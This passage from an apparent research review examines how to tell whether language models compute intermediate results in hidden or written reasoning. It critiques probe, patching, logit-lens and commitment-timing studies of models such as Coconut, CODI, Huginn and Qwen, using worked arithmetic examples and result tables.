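Li and colleagues altered one step and measured how much this changed the prediction read from each later step. In models that wrote their reasoning, a change mostly affected the next step. In Coconut and CODI, the effect often skipped steps, and in Coconut, changing an early vector often affected the last one most.

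A correct procedure can involve skipping. In the puzzle question, 30 is not needed to calculate 40, but both are needed to calculate 70, so the first result should skip the second and affect the third. Skipping can also happen because a later position reads an early vector directly, as in Liang and Pan's experiments. Requiring each vector to affect only the next would be too strict for a model that can reread all its earlier vectors.

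Li and colleagues also stopped the hidden reasoning early and recorded when the correct answer first appeared. On everyday questions, most of the gains came within the first few vectors, while on arithmetic they often continued up to the sixth. However, a question counted as solved once the model had given the correct answer, even if it later switched to a wrong one. The share of solved questions can therefore never fall, and some of its rise may come from answers that were only briefly correct. Measuring convergence time would avoid this.

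The choice of readout also affected when the answer appeared to be settled. For yes-or-no questions on which repeated runs gave different answers, the model's normal output already strongly favoured one answer at the early vectors. With another readout, both answers had support until the last vector, where support for one dropped. The hidden state may therefore still contain an alternative after the output layer favours one answer.

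### Movement without an explanation

Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, studied the trajectories of small versions of Coconut and CODI on school arithmetic problems. They compared the lengths of successive steps using

$$\lambda_t = \log \frac{\lVert z_{t+1} - z_t \rVert}{\lVert z_t - z_{t-1} \rVert},$$

where $z_t$ is the hidden vector at step $t$. If three successive steps have lengths 4, 2 and 3, the values are about −0.69 and 0.41. The measure was negative throughout for CODI and rose sharply at the third step for Coconut. They describe CODI as a stable attractor and Coconut as an unstable, expanding system.

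The measurements do not fully support those labels. A negative value means only that the latest step was shorter than the one before, and six vectors are too few to show where a trajectory would settle. The measure also does not track what happens to nearby states, so it cannot show stability. In a separate test, Duraipandian and colleagues added noise to the inputs, but they acknowledge that linking any of these movements to reasoning would require causal tests.

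CODI's successive steps also tended to point in opposite directions, but Aswal and colleagues found a similar alternation in Coconut and in a model that had only learned to write out its reasoning. The pattern would fit an account in *Scratchpad Thinking* in which even-numbered vectors store numbers and odd-numbered ones carry out operations. It could also come from training on written solutions or from the way researchers read the states, so it isn't evidence that CODI uses a procedure of its own.

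Movement is more informative when combined with interventions. Aswal and colleagues took the swaps that had no effect on ProsQA and tried them on arithmetic. In Coconut and CODI, restoring all the original vectors together recovered much of the output, while restoring one vector had only a small effect. Vectors with little influence on the answer often barely changed from step to step, while influential ones changed in a more structured way. Movement can therefore help researchers choose which vectors to investigate, but they still need interventions to test what those vectors do.

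*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) takes a more favourable view. It argues, from probes and interventions in models with up to 8 billion parameters, that hidden vectors carry meaningful reasoning that researchers can steer. This is compatible with the arithmetic results, where changing the vectors changed the answers, but steering a model towards another answer does not show that it reaches its usual answers one step at a time.

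### The search for steps in Huginn

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for ordered intermediate results in Huginn, a model trained on general text. They gave it arithmetic questions with three one-digit numbers and told it to give only the answer, and it got 19% right. For the main analysis, they kept 67 correctly answered questions whose intermediate and final results were different single digits, such as 2 × 3 + 1, where the results are 6 and 7.

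Lu and colleagues ranked all possible tokens by how strongly each hidden state favoured them. If Huginn worked out 6 before 7, the rank of 6 should have improved first. Instead, both ranks improved quickly in the first few loops, and the final answer generally ranked higher. In most examples, the order reversed around the sixth loop, but they did not explain why.

The readings depended heavily on the method. After the last of the four repeated blocks, the logit lens produced unrelated words such as "friendships" and "impulse", while Huginn's closing blocks produced digits from the same state. After the first repeated block, the logit lens produced digits and the closing blocks produced words such as "answer". Lu and colleagues therefore used each method only after the block where it worked best.

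Without written reasoning, more loops helped Huginn little on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose from 3.1% with four loops to 4.9% with 32, and was no higher with 256. With written reasoning, it scored 24.9% under strict marking and 38.1% under more lenient marking, so the extra loops could not replace the written steps.

The results do not rule out hidden steps, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. Huginn may have memorised the answers to some of these short sums, in which case there would be no intermediate result to find. Averaging ranks over 67 questions could also hide an order that appeared at different times on different questions.

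Sesodia and colleagues offer two further explanations. First, Lu and colleagues trained no linear probes, which in the ring models often found nodes that the logit lens missed. Second, Huginn was trained differently from their own models, with a varying number of loops and a training signal that reaches only the last eight. Ordinary text also lacks a known correct result for each step, so Sesodia and colleagues don't claim that Huginn must contain a staircase.

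Some evidence supports the explanation based on readouts. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) uses several readouts for Huginn, each designed for a different target loop. On a prompt about the capital of the country famous for sushi, the readout for loop 4 showed Tokyo at loops 2 and 3. The main readout, designed for the end of the run, showed it only at loops 14 and 15. A researcher using only the main readout would have dated the answer's appearance much too late.

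Varying the number of loops in training probably doesn't prevent a staircase by itself. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) introduced looped models that follow chains of stored facts, including one trained with varying numbers of loops. Massoli and colleagues found that the entities along a chain still became readable in order in that model. Huginn's lack of a staircase may instead come from its shortened training signal or its general training text.

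A direct test would start by training probes to find the intermediate result in Huginn's states. It should compare questions with the same final answer, such as 2 × 3 + 1 and 2 × 2 + 3, so that the probes cannot succeed by reading the answer. The probes should also fail on an untrained copy of the model.

Researchers could then swap states between runs on 2 × 3 + 1, which gives 7, and 2 × 4 − 5, which gives 3. For example, they could copy the state containing the second question's intermediate result, 8, into the first run. If the later loops add 1 to that result, the answer should be 9. An answer of 3 would be ambiguous, because the copied state might contain either the second run's answer or its instruction to subtract 5. Copying only the part of the state that a probe uses to identify the intermediate result would reduce this problem. Huginn's low accuracy is a practical obstacle because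 the test needs many questions that the model can answer correctly.

### Facts that become available inside the loop

Answering the sushi question requires two facts, that the country is Japan and that its capital is Tokyo. An early appearance of Tokyo in the hidden states doesn't show whether Huginn recalled these facts one after the other or had learned a direct association between sushi and Tokyo. Many real questions also require recall before calculation, so the time before an answer appears may include both.

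The experiments with invented biographies show how long recall alone takes. Massoli and colleagues expressed what a readout could recover in bits:

$$M(t) = H_0 - \text{CE}(t).$$

Here $H_0$ is the uncertainty before reading the state and $\text{CE}(t)$ is the readout's prediction error after loop $t$. With 200 equally likely birth cities, $H_0$ is $\log_2 200$, or 7.64 bits. A readout that does no better than guessing scores 0, and a perfect one scores 7.64.

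The number of loops needed to reach 95% of the final score depended on both the number of people and the number of loops allowed in training.

| People memorised | Four loops allowed | Eight loops allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 50,000 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| 100,000 | 3.8 | 6.7 |

When models were allowed twice as many loops, they took nearly twice as long to recall the same facts, although they recovered almost the same amount of information by the end. Recall spreads out across the available loops, much as the left-to-right procedure did in the group word problems. A long convergence time could therefore reflect how many facts a model has stored or how many loops it trained with, even if the question requires no calculation.

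Similarities between states helped distinguish recognising a name from recalling a fact. Descriptions of the same person in different words produced similar states from the first loop. This was equally true of people who had never appeared in training, so it was not evidence of a stored fact. In later loops, the states for people who shared a detail, such as an employer or birth city, also became more alike, but only if the model had learned those people's biographies.

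Ordinary 44-layer and 88-layer models with the same width and separate weights for each layer recalled the same facts later than the looped models did. They reached half their final score after 81% to 88% of their layers, compared with 23% to 65% for the looped models. The nodes on the ring also became readable late in the model with separate layers. The biographies required only recall, so late readability alone cannot show which kind of task a model is solving.

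Following a chain of stored facts requires both recall and step-by-step computation. Sesodia and colleagues had not tested this combination because their prompts contained every link. The models from *Loop, Think, & Generalize* could follow 12 stored facts in five or six loops, so they recalled at least two facts per loop on average. When Massoli and colleagues swapped an intermediate entity early in a ten-hop run, the new final answer almost never appeared before the fifth loop, when the model gave it in 77% to 98% of cases. This delay is further evidence that the copied state did not already contain the final answer.

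These chains contain no arithmetic, so they don't show how a model handles a question such as how many years apart two people were born. Researchers could test that by asking the question twice, once with both birth years in the prompt and once without. The difference in convergence time would estimate how long recall takes, and swapping one of the recalled years would show whether the later loops use it in the subtraction.

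## Applying the tests to models that write out their reasoning

A model that writes out its reasoning puts its intermediate results into the text, where later steps can use them, but it may not need them. It may already have the answer before it writes anything, either from memory or from working it out while reading the question. Each generated token counts as one step here, so researchers can compare the hidden states at the end of the question with those at every later token.

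### Reading sub-answers before and during the writing

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, using short arithmetic problems such as "A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?". Following the format of three worked examples, the model writes A=1+B, B=2+3, B=5, A=1+B, A=1+5, A=6. The sub-answer is 5 and the final answer is 6. Most of the nine models they tested solved almost every problem of this type.

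The researchers trained a separate linear probe for every token position, layer and variable, and tested the probes on equations they had not been trained on. In Qwen2.5-7B, before the model began writing, the best probes identified the sub-answer 50.5% of the time and the final answer 17.9% of the time. The latter is probably no better than guessing the most common answer, since the result was exactly 17.8% for five of the other models. Within the written steps, probes identified the values the model needed with about 95% to 100% accuracy.

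On three-step problems, probes passed 90% accuracy on the three values in order, each in the equation where the model wrote that value down. When the question stated a value, probes could read it perfectly before the model began writing. Probe accuracy never passed 44% for a value that the answer didn't require.

Kudo and colleagues also copied in hidden states from runs on other problems, one equation and four layers at a time. Replacing states in the written steps could change the final answer, while replacing states in the question had little effect. When the model was about to write the 5 in A=1+5, the states at B=5 mattered, not those at B=2+3, so the model seems to reuse the result it has written instead of adding again. They conclude that models compute their answers as they write.

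The order of the values is weak evidence for this, because the text puts them in that order. The swaps also left the text unchanged, so a model that had its answer early could still have relied on the written digits. Qwen2.5-7B did not always need the written steps, since it solved 77.8% of the two-step problems without them.

The high scores within the written steps may also come from the model preparing its next word. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on reasoning problems with several candidate answers. They probed the token just before the model named a wrong candidate. In Qwen3.5-4B, one probe identified the candidate about to appear 96.6% of the time, while another identified the final answer 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. A probe that scores 100% just before the model writes a value therefore doesn't show when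 the model worked it out. The low scores before the model starts writing are the more important part of Kudo and colleagues' evidence.

### How copied digits can look like a sum

Shalev Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, argues that scores from before the writing are ambiguous too. Suppose a hidden state holds copies of the digits 2 and 3, which the model has not added. A linear probe can still report 5 by giving each candidate $s$ the score

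$$s(d_1 + d_2) - \tfrac{1}{2}s^2,$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the copied digits. The candidates 4, 5 and 6 score 12, 12.5 and 12, so the probe picks 5. The probe has done the addition, and testing it on new equations would not reveal this because the same rule works for any digits.

A low score doesn't prove that a value is absent either. Shalev Merin made ten versions of each question that differed in a single digit, then subtracted the average of the ten hidden states from each one. This removes what the versions share and leaves only the effect of the digit. At the last token of the prompt, a probe on these differences identified the digit with average accuracies of about 79% or more in four models. An ordinary probe, which is given one question at a time, reached 12% to 27%, and at most 52% even after training on 45,000 questions. In one model, the probe on differences could even identify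 a colour word in an irrelevant sentence almost perfectly.

Shalev Merin therefore tests a possible intermediate result in several ways:

1. Train the same probe on the input digits alone. If the hidden state gives no better score, copied digits can explain the result. This test uses remainders, such as the sum modulo 5, which are harder for a linear probe to get from copies.
2. Compare problems that differ only in whether they add or subtract. With 5 and 2, the needed value is 7 in one version and 3 in the other. A state that merely mixes the digits could make both values readable in both versions, whereas a computed value should follow the sign. The signal must also exceed what artificial mixtures of the inputs produce.
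3. Remove the directions that carry the copied digits, swap the remaining part that carries the value with that from another problem, and see whether the output changes.

When applied to a value the model was about to write, the swap changed it to the other problem's value in 61% of pairs. The first version of the add-or-subtract test failed on a value the model was certainly computing. Shalev Merin replaced it with a version that passed on new problems, but in small models it also responded to values the model held without using.

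### Which conclusions survive

Shalev Merin repeated Kudo and colleagues' experiment on Qwen2.5-7B with a narrower set of problems. Before the model began writing, a standard probe read the sub-answer with 64% accuracy and the final answer with 32%. The hidden states contained more than separate copies of the digits, but their contents did not clearly change with the sign. An early sub-answer is therefore unconfirmed but still possible, because in the control experiment the test was also unclear three tokens before the model wrote a sub-answer.

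The swaps were more informative in a shorter format, where the model writes the sub-answer without first repeating its equation. Copying the whole state at the end of that equation in the question changed the written sub-answer in 96% of pairs. This result alone does not show that the model had already added the digits, because copying only the directions for the equation's last digit also worked in 96% of pairs. Copying the sub-answer's directions without that digit worked in 2%, so the state mostly held an input for the model to add later.

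Shalev Merin then had the model answer directly and tested whether it carried the sub-answer from its equation to the answer. The test used pairs of problems with the same final answer, such as 1 + 5 and 2 + 4, where the second number is the sub-answer. If the model carries the 4 on its own, copying it into the first problem should change the answer from 6 to 1 + 4 = 5.

Replacing every layer's state at all five positions between the equation and the token before the answer gave the predicted result in only 0.2% to 0.3% of pairs. Replacing the states at the differing digit did so in 88% to 90%. The model therefore seems to draw directly on the digits when it answers. Replacing the five positions gave the other problem's answer in 8% of pairs with different answers, so the model may weakly represent the answer, or some combination of the inputs, before writing the answer.

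For direct answers, these results support Kudo and colleagues' conclusion that Qwen2.5-7B does not carry a finished sub-answer forward from the question. When the model writes out its steps, Shalev Merin's tests cannot show whether it had the sub-answer beforehand. Probe scores are a poor guide to when the computation happens. At the last token of the prompt before a direct answer, a probe read the sub-answer with up to 58% accuracy, but replacing the whole state there had no effect. The re-test covered one of the nine models and one level of difficulty.

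*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) found a similar gap in longer additions. Probes could read the carries from the prompt in versions of Olmo-3-7B, but in 64 pairs of problems, activation patching never produced the full answer expected from a changed carry. The probes may have relied on copied digits here as well, since whether a column carries usually depends only on whether its two digits add up to 10 or more. Dalton notes that the patches may also have been applied in the wrong place.

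### Answers that are readable before the reasoning

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) reached a different conclusion on yes-or-no questions. They asked five models whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether an action is socially acceptable, whether a statement about sport is plausible, and whether a conclusion follows from a description. They used probes at the last token before the reasoning to predict the model's eventual answer.

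The table gives the results as AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column gives the average gain in accuracy from writing out the reasoning.

| Task | AUC before the reasoning | Gain from reasoning (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99 to 1.00 | 1.2 |
| Social judgement | 0.99 to 1.00 | −0.2 |
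| Sport | 0.81 to 0.96 | 9.4 |
| Logical deduction | 0.69 to 0.88 | 9.7 |

Cox and colleagues then steered the models by adding the probe's direction to the hidden states as the models wrote. This often changed the answer, and did so more often than adding random directions of the same length. Some models invented facts to fit the new answer. One wrote, for example, that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others stated correct facts and then drew a conclusion that contradicted them.

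The steering continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have influenced the answer directly instead of changing an earlier decision. The invented facts suggest that the steering also affected the reasoning. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter test would stop steering before the model states its answer.

Replacing the written reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of previously correct answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But an answer that stays the same need not have existed before the reasoning. On logical deduction, where the probes were weakest, the ellipsis also changed at most 20% of answers. The models may have worked out the unchanged answers at the moment they had to give them.

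### How far task type reconciles the findings

Both groups tested a version of Qwen2.5-7B, so the choice of model alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement. The difference between their tasks is a better explanation. A model can often judge an anachronism by recalling a few facts as it reads, whereas in Kudo and colleagues' problems it needs the result of one calculation before it can do the next. The early answer was also harder to read in logical deduction, which requires the model to combine several statements.

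*Reasoning Theater* (2026) supports this account. On MMLU, a set of exam questions that mostly test recall, probes identified the final answer from the start of the reasoning, well before the written text revealed it. On harder questions that need several steps, the answer that probes could read developed along with the text. Han and colleagues also found that the final answer was more readable than the next candidate when Qwen3-8B reasoned about MMLU questions, the reverse of their main result. However, the model, task and probe all differed between those two experiments.

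Task type explains only part of these results. Reasoning improved accuracy on the sport questions almost as much as on logical deduction, yet the early answers to the sport questions were much easier to read. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports that when the answer settles depends more on model family than on task difficulty. It compared only reasoning benchmarks, so recall and multi-step problems could still differ. Cox and colleagues also found that, in a model trained specifically to reason, the early answer was harder to read on most tasks and steering had little effect.

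The scores are also not directly comparable, because a probe for a yes-or-no answer only needs to detect a general property such as "implausible", while a probe for arithmetic must identify an exact digit.

### Stopping the model after each step

Another test for an early answer is to interrupt the model's reasoning and ask for the answer immediately. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) did this on 200 school mathematics problems.

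| Model | Question only | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | After step 4 | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.015 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.015 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.49 |

After the first step, each model could answer fewer than 5% of the problems it eventually solved. So for most problems the models couldn't report an answer early, though they might have held one in their hidden states and failed to produce it when interrupted. The gradual rise in this percentage also doesn't mean that each answer developed gradually, because some problems need fewer steps than others.

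Garcia found that models behave differently when they read a finished solution. Given correct reasoning that ended with a wrong answer, Qwen2.5-7B repeated the wrong answer every time, while the 32B model did so only 1% of the time. Tests that alter a finished solution may therefore show how a model reads the text rather than how it found the answer. The same concern applies to Kudo and colleagues' swaps, because the model had to continue from fixed text.

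### Measuring when the answer settles

When a model commits to an answer depends on how commitment is defined. Suppose the correct answer is 6, and a model interrupted after each of five steps answers 5, 6, 4, 6 and 6. *Drop the Act* (2026) defines commitment as the first correct answer, which comes after step 2. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) uses the last change of answer, which comes after step 4. By that measure, about 32% to 67% of the reasoning tokens on difficult benchmarks came after the answer had settled. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, the figure reached 87%.

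Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, measure the model's preference without interrupting it. For a yes-or-no question, they calculate

$$\delta_t = \log P_t(\text{yes}) - \log P_t(\text{no}),$$

where $P_t$ is the probability the model would give to each verdict if it came next after token $t$. The preference has settled at the first token where it favours the eventual answer, $|\delta_t|$ is at least 2, and the preference does not switch again before the verdict appears. A value of 2 corresponds to a probability of about 88% if "yes" and "no" are the only options.

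In one test, Qwen3-4B had to say whether the sum of four numbers was even. It gave its verdict after about 43 tokens on average. Its preference for one answer settled about 17 tokens earlier, when it had already written more than half of the text before the verdict. When it had to say whether one sum was larger than another, its preference settled about 31 tokens before the verdict, within roughly the first six tokens. This may be because a rough estimate is often enough to compare two sums, while parity depends on all four numbers.

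The measure tracks which answer the model will give, whether or not that answer is right. In eight of the comparison problems, the model settled on a wrong answer an average of 19 tokens before stating it. The measure also depends on how the researchers word the possible verdicts. They can confirm that a preference has settled only after the run ends. Steering could change $\delta_t$ without reliably changing the written answer.

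### Using movement to predict success

Other researchers use hidden states to predict whether an answer will be correct. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, measure how far the state in each layer moves from one token to the next. For each token, they combine these distances into a weighted average:

$$m_t = \sum_{l} w_{t,l}\, d_{t,l}.$$

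Here $d_{t,l}$ is how far the state in layer $l$ moves from the previous token to token $t$, and the weight $w_{t,l}$ is larger for layers that change the state more from the layer before. If the states in two layers move by 2 and 6 and their weights are 0.25 and 0.75, $m_t$ is 5. The score for a response, called StALT, is the average of $m_t$ over its tokens.

In models trained to reason, correct answers tended to have higher scores than incorrect ones, and the difference was larger in mathematics and science than in subjects such as history and law. Response length could explain this difference, because these models write less on problems they get right, but in one model the score still predicted success among responses of similar length.

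Furuya and Tanimura interpret the pattern as a sign of extended internal computation. The comparison between correct and incorrect answers doesn't establish this, because a model can recall a correct answer or make a mistake while calculating. The difference between subjects is more relevant, but mathematical text also contains different tokens from text about history. A state can move simply because the tokens change, as in the recurrent language model described earlier.

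Early predictions of correctness often reflect how difficult the question is. *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.77 to 0.88 for predicting correctness from the first 20% of a response. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), a probe could predict success to some extent after four tokens, and did better on easy questions than on hard ones. A probe can predict success by recognising easy questions, without detecting anything about how the model solves them.

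Comparing several answers to the same question removes this advantage. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that early hidden states added little to predictions across questions once the researchers accounted for difficulty, but could still help distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. That makes them useful for choosing between attempts, but not necessarily for telling recall from computation, because both attempts could use the same method.

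### Recalled from training or worked out from the question

A model that has an answer before it writes out its reasoning may still have computed that answer in several internal steps. Shalev Merin's control experiment used prompts such as "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". Qwen2.5-7B never writes the country's name, but it could identify the country while reading the city's name.

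At the city's last token, replacing the part of the hidden state that identified the country changed the answer to the other country's capital in 79% of pairs. At the last token of the prompt, the country was readable with at least 92% accuracy from layer 12 onwards, but replacing the state there had no effect through layer 20. The answer thus seems to depend on the country, which the model identifies early and never writes out. The model learned each fact in training, but combining the facts takes more than one step.

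Each country in such a test has one capital, so the part that appears to identify the country could instead represent the capital. Researchers could check this by copying that part from a question about one country's currency into a question about another country's capital. If the model then names the first country's capital, the copied part probably represented the country.

The direct arithmetic answers are harder to classify. Qwen2.5-7B combined the digits late, and the digits' tokens stopped affecting the answer after layer 23 of 28. Shalev Merin points out that this would also fit a memorised table indexed by the problem's three digits. With two possible signs in each equation, such a table would need at most 4,000 entries. Three-digit numbers would raise the maximum to 4 billion, making a complete table much less plausible, although the model could still use a shortcut.

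Changing a number in a public benchmark question can show whether a model repeats a memorised answer, as in the multilingual test described earlier. If the early answer changes correctly with the number, researchers can look for the new intermediate result in the hidden states and replace it with another value before the model starts writing. If the early answer then matches the result of combining the replacement value with the numbers in the question, that would be good evidence that the model had worked it out from the prompt.
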